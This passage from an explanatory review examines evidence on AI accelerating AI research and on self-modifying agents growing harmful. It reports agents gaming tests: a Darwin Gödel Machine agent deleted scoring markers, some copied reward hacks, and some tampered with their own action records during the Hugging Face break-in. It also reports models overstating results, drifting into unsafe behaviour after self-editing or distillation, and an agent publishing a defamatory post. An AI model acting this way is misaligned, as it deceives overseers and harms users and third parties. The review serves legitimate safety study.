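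The fourfold figure is probably too high, which strengthens the conclusion that the loop was not yet sustaining itself. But the 15 per cent threshold assumes the returns ratio of 1. Tenfold efficiency growth gives a ratio of 2.1, which lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. The average also combines early models with recent ones, which have helped researchers much more.

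Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that the other estimates combine. "Capability" is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" is how much work it does per chip on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, because the tasks that still need people limit overall progress if only efficiency improves, and the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks if only capability does. He estimated the returns on capability at 3.45, partly from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and the returns on efficiency at 1.07.

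He then ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible values, and an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the runs. Tadepalli warns that this figure is only the share of runs from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. In another 37 per cent, capability grew fast enough for an explosion but efficiency did not. No explosions occurred in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85 per cent of runs in the fastest fifth. Better data on efficiency growth would resolve more of the uncertainty than better data on everything else in the model combined. His model leaves out the compute that experiments and training need, so if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate of σ is right, 49 per cent is too high.

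### How the gains could run out

The growth model has no upper limit, but every real process does. For example, a program that already runs at half a chip's theoretical speed can become only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at some parts of research than others, which could produce "growth spurts" that end when the easy part is nearly perfect. The rest of the work would then limit the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes, because it takes as long as before.

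AI systems could also improve quickly only in coding, mathematics and other areas where a program can check the answer. Those skills may be enough to sustain a loop of software improvements but not to run a company or win a war. A takeover would need broader abilities, and in subjects such as biology these may depend on slow and expensive feedback from the real world. Ordinary text is also running short, and Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. However, a system that is good only at software might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it in every area.

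Experiments with language models provide some evidence that self-improvement loops run out. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) review methods in which a model criticises and revises its own work. They find, much as El Louadi argued, that the gains usually flatten after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Training successive models on the output of earlier ones can also cause "model collapse", in which unusual but valuable material gradually disappears. Much of this research dates from 2023 and 2024, and it mostly concerns models with no outside source of truth, unlike an agent that tests its code on a real computer.

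Zhang and colleagues suspect a deeper barrier, similar to von Neumann's critical level of complexity. They think a system needs an adequate description of itself to keep improving on its own without limit, and that today's models have only fragments of one. This is a hypothesis, supported by proofs about idealised programs. It may hold for a model that rewrites its own weights directly. But human engineers have steadily built better models without a full description of those models or of their own brains, and agents that train a successor in the same way might not need one either.

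### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were in universities, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify all the other risks.

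Most interviewees, 17 in all, expected AI to become very good at coding first, then to handle parts of research, and finally to run whole projects. They disagreed about what would happen next. Only two interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Interviewees named compute as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

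Fifteen researchers distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since an AI can easily produce any number of ideas. This matters to the dispute over chips because an AI that cannot judge an idea has to test it, and a million such AI researchers would need chips for a great many experiments.

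People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One former company researcher attributed the difference to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". Company staff may know more, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to impress investors. Academics have the opposite incentive. A PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

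The researchers also disagreed about whether companies would release AI that could do research. Of the 20 who addressed the question clearly, half expected companies to keep it for their own use, and a fifth expected them to release it. The paper's abstract gives 17 of 25 for internal use, which does not match its results. In ten interviews, researchers mentioned limited compute as a reason for secrecy, because chips that serve customers cannot speed up research. In ten, they mentioned the need for revenue as a reason for release. If companies do keep such AI to themselves, outsiders may be unable to measure the growth rate on which all the models depend.

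These numbers describe the people interviewed, not AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. They found many of the invitees through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and others through personal contacts and recommendations, which probably favoured people who already took the subject seriously. A single author sorted the answers into themes, and Claude classified the positions shown in the charts. The interviews took place before the advances of 2026, so some doubters may have changed their minds since.

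## How much AI now improves AI

Since those interviews, several groups have tried to measure how much AI speeds up its own development. The most important work happens inside companies that publish little about it, but researchers have also built smaller self-improving systems that anyone can examine.

### Agents that rewrite their own harness

The best-known of these is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune and several colleagues introduced in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025). Its name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 idea of a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Nobody found a practical way to produce such proofs, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its rewrites instead.

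The system starts with an archive containing one simple coding agent. In each round, it picks a parent agent from the archive. The parent studies a record of its own failures, proposes a change and edits its own code. The new agent then takes a coding test. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. The system keeps lower-scoring agents because a change that lowers the score now may make an improvement possible several rounds later.

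After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves better editing tools and a way to produce several solutions and choose among them. Versions of the system without the archive or without self-editing did worse.

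The underlying model never changed, so the system was making better use of ability the model already had. The system also couldn't change how it chose parents or maintained the archive. Even a perfect harness is limited by what its model can do, and companies have since raised that limit by training new models. According to Anthropic, SWE-bench scores rose from the low single digits to nearly perfect in two years.

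One agent also cheated. Agents sometimes claimed to have run tests when they hadn't, so the researchers scored them on avoiding such false claims. The scoring program looked for markers that the harness printed whenever an agent used a tool. The agent removed the code that printed the markers, against its instructions, and got a perfect score without solving the problem. The researchers could trace the edit because the archive recorded each agent's ancestry.

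Later systems have loosened some of the original's limits. An agent with a high score can still produce poor offspring, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well all its descendants perform. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while it works on a task instead of waiting for a new round. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes both. The most ambitious successor is Hyperagents, in which agents can also edit the procedure that makes the edits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that it made gains in several kinds of task. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, Hyperagents can change the improver I and the harness H, but not the model M, which still comes from the company that trained it.

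### Anthropic's figures on its own work

Anthropic's June essay gives unusually detailed figures on how an AI company uses AI. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its programs, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

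Anthropic's repeated tests are easier to interpret. The company gives each new model the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Salvaggio would expect AI to improve fastest at easily checked work like this.

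Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, chose a poor next step. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when people chose badly, so a score above 50 per cent doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, though measuring it depends on Claude judging fairly.

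Anthropic also let a team of agents work on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Success meant closing the gap between how well the weak supervisor did on its own and how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not work as well on full-sized models.

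### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

These figures come from the company they describe. Anthropic also let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, investigate inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look so far at whether AI is speeding up a leading company. Its team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees, studied data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models free of charge.

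METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

That figure is uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, which covers statistical error in this one analysis, runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

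The scores might also show a single jump instead of a lasting acceleration. Mythos Preview scored far above earlier models, and someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the possibility that Mythos Preview was a larger model that had used more compute, in which case the jump would not last. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR also had scores for unreleased models, and Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these rule out a jump with no change of pace. But they do not rule out a jump followed by a smaller acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) replotted the scores and found that a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before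 fits them quite well. A jump adds to progress only once, so dprkay's version implies slower future progress than a lasting 1.9-fold acceleration would.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If that means 80 per cent of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

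Readers cannot check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including measures of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say that the redactions had affected the case for them. It also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

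The redactions matter most for predicting what happens next. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That conclusion bears on the dispute about chips for experiments, but the redactions prevent the public from checking it.

METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. That check would have helped show whether safety research was keeping up, which Chan and colleagues think much of the danger depends on.

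### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration in AI development, meant to warn people before AI can improve itself without human help. The company crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and if AI's contribution plausibly explains the difference.

Anthropic's published assessments have moved towards it during 2026. In February its risk report rated the risk of catastrophe from AI research automation as very low. METR (2026) agreed only because of other evidence, and judged that the report itself did not support the conclusion. The report relied partly on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the report concentrated on full automation, although AI could speed up research a great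 deal before automating all of it.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure than before because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", or stop registering improvement, Benzinga (2026) reported. In the private version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that it had exceeded two, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

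METR assessed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), thinks Anthropic already meets it. She writes in a personal capacity, and did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

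It is hard to say who is right, because the threshold can be interpreted in several ways. METR compared recent progress with the average since March 2024, whereas Anthropic's policy calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If that rate was above the average, the ratio is below 1.9. The answer also depends on whether AI must cause the whole doubling or only most of it. If AI caused 80 per cent of the extra speed, the ratio due to AI alone would be 1.7. The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters for a company's policy but is well within the error of these measurements.

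### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra argues that doubling progress is a much bigger change than it sounds, because researchers' labour is only one of several inputs to progress. If AI has doubled progress by speeding up labour alone, it must have made that labour much more than twice as fast.

Her first step separates software from training compute. AI ability depends on both how much compute goes into a model and how efficiently the software uses it, and their growth rates add up. Set the old rate of progress at 1, and let s be the share of it that came from better software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and total progress rises to m, software must advance faster by a factor of

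(m − (1 − s)) / s

*My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 0.6 to 0.8 for s. With m = 2, software has to advance 2.25 to 2.7 times as fast. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because nobody knows exactly how large the speed-up is or how much of it comes from AI.

The second step separates labour from the compute that researchers use for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that each can partly replace the other:

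software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its previous trend, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in software, so a 2- to 3-fold gain in software requires a 4- to 9-fold gain in labour.

Finally, Cotra accounts for ideas getting harder to find. After several months at the faster pace, researchers have used up many of the easy improvements, while the human workforce has grown no faster than before, so AI must contribute more and more to maintain the pace. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about 10, though she says the true figure could be much higher or lower.

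The size of the original acceleration makes a large difference. The table shows the gain in labour from the first two steps when s is 0.6.

| Overall progress | Software progress | Research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 1.9 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 18.8 |

METR said it would not be surprised by a figure near the top or the bottom row, so its data are consistent with a gain in labour of anywhere from about 2 to 19 before Cotra's last step. The result depends just as much on the equal weights. If overall progress doubles, labour must rise about fourfold if it has 70 per cent of the weight, and about 26-fold if it has 30 per cent.

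The formula also assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute is exactly 1, midway between the views in the dispute about chips. If σ were 0.5, extra labour could at most double software progress, so labour alone could not explain a pace of 1.9. Either labour can replace compute more easily than that, or something besides labour contributed. METR's result is therefore evidence against a very tight compute bottleneck, if the acceleration is as large as METR thinks and AI labour caused it.

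Cotra notes that her estimate fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. But people are bad at judging how much AI raises their productivity. METR criticised Anthropic's February survey partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. Anthropic itself thinks the fourfold gain its researchers reported in March was too high.

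People also mean different things by "productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict meaning, in which a fourfold gain is as useful as letting every employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. It doubts that the earlier figure of four meets that standard. Cotra's figure of ten uses the same standard. She pictures researchers who live through ten days for every day that passes outside, which she thinks is worth more than having ten times as many staff.

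*My picture of the present in AI* made the opposite calculation, which shows why METR's result surprised some people. It estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of research labour and labour is only one input to progress. According to Mowshowitz, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

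Cotra says that if faster research produces better AI, which then speeds up research further, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR measured one year of acceleration, which isn't enough to show that each gain is now producing a larger one.

### A faster company and a closed loop

None of these figures shows what would happen without people. A company can double its pace by having agents write code and run experiments while people choose the problems, catch mistakes and decide what goes into the next model. In a closed loop, AI would do those things too, and people would no longer limit the pace of progress.

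METR's figure of 1.9 is for people and AI working together. The same assessment found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar division of labour. Agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, but very little of what they wrote was high-level planning. People still decided what to work on and which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

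In November, OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. A company's staff can step in when an agent fails, but if agents work without people, one failed task may ruin the whole project. If a project consists of five such research tasks, each with an independent 46 per cent chance of success, agents complete it alone about 2 per cent of the time (0.46⁵). Much depends on whether agents can tell that they have failed, because if they could, and made up to four independent attempts at each task, that figure would rise to about 64 per cent.

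Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) suggests that AI models often can't match human researchers at inventing training methods. Epoch gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to run and asked them to invent a method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their reports. An AI that overstates its results may build a useless change into its successor, and then build further changes on top of it.

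This result is very different from the 97 per cent that Anthropic's agents achieved on their safety problem, but comparing the two isn't fair because the models and problems were different. Anthropic's agents competed with two people who had worked for about a week, while Epoch's had to match a finished method already known to work.

Kirgis and colleagues tested a broader kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), the experiment with unpublished papers that Salvaggio describes. Although the agents did all the engineering, the papers' authors rejected both results. Two projects are a small sample, and newer models have appeared since. Even so, the agents failed at what a closed loop needs most, producing a result that an expert would accept without having steered the work.

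The strongest evidence on the other side is *TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), which separates research judgement from engineering. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

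That weakens the argument that AI can run experiments but can't tell which ones are worth running. In Cotra's calculation, if AI made all of Anthropic's experiment compute go 2.3 times as far, labour would need to rise only about 2.7-fold, instead of 6.3-fold, for overall progress to reach 1.9. But eight tasks can't show that this happens across a whole company. People also chose the questions in *TasteVal*, whereas an AI designing its own successor would have to choose them itself. Choosing which project to start may be harder to learn than using good judgement within one.

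Forecasts of a closed loop often extrapolate from benchmarks, which may make agents look more independent than they are. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such extrapolations with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolations put the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time at 33 times the figure from OpenAI's data and 41 times the figure from Google's, and the gap was growing. Real tasks are harder than tests with a fixed answer because they have unclear goals and depend on other people's work. But Naam's comparison does not contradict METR's figure of 1.9, since a company can speed up greatly even if its agents need frequent help.

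OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Epoch's experiment is one way to check whether such a system can work alone, but it is hard to repeat because each new test needs a human discovery that the models have not yet been exposed to. Two newer models did better on the same task without fully solving it, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

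## Whether agents that change themselves turn harmful

Fast self-improvement is most dangerous if agents become more harmful as they change, which could happen without anyone intending it. A flawed score can reward harmful changes, an agent's edits to its own instructions can carry over into situations they don't suit, and a model can pass harmful behaviour to its successor through training data. Researchers have produced all three effects in experiments, though mostly with small models or in artificial settings.

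### Selection by a flawed score

Suppose a company scores its agents by how many tasks they finish in a day and keeps whichever version scores highest. One version asks permission before it deletes anything, which takes up 5 per cent of its time. A version that never asks finishes about 5 per cent more tasks, so the company keeps that one. If a safe habit lowers the score by c, it survives only when the score also includes a reward w for the habit, and

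w > c

In this example w is zero, so the habit disappears although nobody wanted it to. The agent that cheated its way to a perfect score in the Darwin Gödel Machine also benefited from a gap between a score and its purpose.

According to *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an agent whose safe behaviour falls by 1 per cent in each generation, too little for a tester to notice, loses about 40 per cent of it after 50 generations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). This assumes that testers compare each version only with the one before. If they compared each version with the original, they would see a loss of more than 10 per cent by the eleventh generation.

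*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looked for such losses in models that train themselves. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself coding tasks and learns from solving them, and nothing in the training rewards it for refusing harmful requests. When the researchers trained two small models this way for 200 steps, the share of harmful requests that the models handled safely drifted downwards. Another system, SEAgent, learns to operate a computer by practising the kinds of task it has recently failed. After this practice, it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing websites.

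The damage may have come from further training in general rather than from the agent directing its own training. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which further training on entirely harmless data also weakened a model's safety training, regardless of who chose the data. An ordinary remedy may therefore work, since a company can mix safety training into each round. But the company has to keep doing so, and if the loop runs without people, there may be nobody to add it.

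A score can also come from customers. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of which past actions had earned good feedback. In more than 60 per cent of the cases, leading models of 2025 chose the action with the best record even though it harmed the user or the business. A service agent offered refunds that nobody had requested because refunds had pleased earlier customers. A medical agent advised a gunshot victim to breathe deeply. The researchers wrote the records by hand to favour the harmful action, so this rate doesn't show how often real records would mislead an agent.

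### Instructions that outlast their purpose

An agent can lose safe behaviour without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on a large open model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, fix software bugs for three rounds and write down the strategies it had learned. They then asked it for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of the requests without its notes and 54.4 per cent with them. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The notes came from ordinary bug-fixing, but their advice on how to get a job done probably made the agent more willing to do any job, including a harmful one. Deleting the notes would restore the original agent, since its weights had not changed.

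*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studies how a lesson that helps an agent with one task can cause harm in a later one. Its agents work as personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to 89 files that include email, calendars, and financial and health records. To prepare for a medical appointment, an assistant may have to combine an email, an insurance record and a calendar entry. If it then writes itself a rule to always gather everything relevant, it may later hand the same records to the user's employer. Each of the benchmark's 48 sequences starts with tasks in which the agent can rewrite its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then switch off further changes and give the agent new tasks that it could complete safely.

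Agents that had changed themselves usually completed more of these later tasks, but they also failed safety tests that unchanged copies passed. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Das and colleagues kept only safety tests that an unchanged agent had passed, then reworded the tasks to find versions that the changed agent would fail. The results show that such failures happen, but not how common they are in normal use. Das and colleagues also found that the failures left signs in the agents' written reasoning, and that a monitor reading it could catch much of the unsafe behaviour with few false alarms.

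The incident that josephg described on Hacker News is the best-known example of this outside a laboratory, but the evidence for it is weaker than he made it sound. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting program. Willison (2026) reports that Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request, and that the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The post, about 1,100 words long, included invented facts. The agent later published an apology.

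The agent's anonymous operator then came forward and shared its SOUL.md file. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's account on The Shamblog, prints it in full. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to have strong opinions and not let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". It contains nothing malicious and none of the tricks people use to get round a model's safety training. It ends with an invitation for the agent to update the file as it learns who it is.

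The operator claimed not to have ordered or read the attack, and not to know when the line "Don't stand down" was added to the file. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted on its own at 75 per cent, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20 per cent, and that a person wrote the post while pretending to be an AI at 5 per cent. But the 75 per cent covers two explanations. The operator may have written a combative file and left the agent to it, or the agent may have made the file combative through its own edits. The chance that self-editing was the main cause must be lower than 75 per cent. Shambaugh suspects a mixture, since some lines contain human spelling mistakes and others read like AI writing, but nobody has a log that would settle it.

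The harm did not depend much on who wrote the file. The operator's usual guidance was "you respond, dont ask me", and the agent kept running for six days after the post appeared. Someone checking the file daily might have spotted the line, whoever added it.

### Habits that pass through training data

Companies often train a new model on the output of an older one, a process called distillation. They can filter harmful material out of this output. But in 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model could pass on a trait through data with no visible connection to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

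*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental design in which researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction, but it may still say cats when asked for its favourite animal.

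Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tried the same thing with a dangerous habit instead of a harmless taste for cats. They used 150 tasks to train a teacher agent to delete files and accounts, then recorded it doing 400 safe jobs, such as reading files and writing reports. They threw out every record containing a word like "delete", "remove" or "erase", or the name of a destructive tool, and trained a student agent on the rest. Finally, they gave the student ambiguous jobs, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or take a milder step such as archiving it.

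The student's first real step was destructive in 35.5 per cent of 1,500 trials, compared with 1.2 per cent for the same model without this training. In a more realistic version, where the agent could look around first and its commands took effect, it permanently destroyed something in 33.9 per cent of attempts, compared with 6.4 per cent without the training. Results in the main experiment ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 per cent across training runs, so a single run would have been a poor guide to the risk.

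In three runs, the filter kept only 64, 245 and 127 of the teacher's 400 records, while it kept at least 397 from each of the harmless teachers used for comparison. A company would find nothing wrong with the surviving records, but it might suspect the teacher if it asked why so many others had failed.

Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is a robust effect. Most experiments on it use LoRA, a training method that saves computing power by adding a small set of adjustable numbers to a model and leaving its original weights unchanged. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the standing instruction at the start of each conversation. In one test, a student model named wolves 9 per cent of the time before training. After training, it did so 50 per cent of the time with the instruction it had seen in training, but only 13 per cent without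 it. Dang and colleagues also used LoRA throughout, so the same objection may apply to their deleting agents. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect in OpenAI's models too, but OpenAI doesn't publish how it trains models for customers, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains that result.

Subliminal learning also works best when teacher and student start from the same base model. A successor with its own pretraining would be harder to influence this way, although Dang and colleagues found some transfer between two different families of models. In the story *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has to solve alignment before it can build a successor that shares its aims. If habits passed on by themselves, a misaligned system could shape its successor without understanding how. But a tendency to delete files is much simpler than an aim, and nobody has shown that a long-term plan can pass through number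 lists or file reports.

Good behaviour can also pass from teacher to student. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the teacher mostly determined where a student misbehaved, while the training data affected how much of that misbehaviour appeared. A well-behaved teacher or almost any kind of data showing good behaviour restored the student's good behaviour, so a company that knows it has a problem can probably fix it. Noticing the problem may be harder, because in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* students misbehaved more when they worked as agents but looked normal on broad tests of misalignment.

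### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams can also pick up bad habits from one another without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions told the agent to report a faulty test and forbade it to write code that merely produced the answer the test expected. Some agents could read a record of their teammates' work, which marked each piece as accepted or rejected.

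The results below come from several of the experiments, all with the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

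Vaid suggests two explanations. The label may act as permission. This fits the audit experiment, in which the note withdrawing the label cut cheating from 96 to 68 per cent. The record also gives agents a working method, which would explain why many copied a cheat even after a reviewer had rejected it. Catching a cheat is therefore not enough to stop other agents from copying it if they can still read it.

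Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents also started cheating without a planted example. When agents in teams learned that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. The share of cheats rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

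Other results are more reassuring. All 84 copies of Claude Opus 5.5 that saw a cheat the system had accepted reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's, so no company's models are reliably immune. Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, however, 82 per cent still cheated after a warning.

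The habit matters for self-improvement mainly if it lasts. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70 per cent of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39 per cent, so most of the effect had gone. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. All the models had fixed weights, and Vaid leaves open what would happen if an accepted cheat entered the data used to train the next model.

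### The break-in at Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the Associated Press joked that James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, "did warn us" (quoted in Newport, *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*). METR's investigation found that the agents were trying to learn how the test scored them, a much more ordinary motive than Skynet's.

The test's designers had unintentionally given some of the agents impossible tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), within hours the agents found a general way to produce the right answers. But they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got those answers and fail them for cheating. They therefore spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer.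 The scorer did not check how they had got their answers, so the ones they already had would have been enough.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and because they tended to help one another. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. When they tampered with records of their own actions, they did it to fool the scorer, though a person reading those records could also have been misled.

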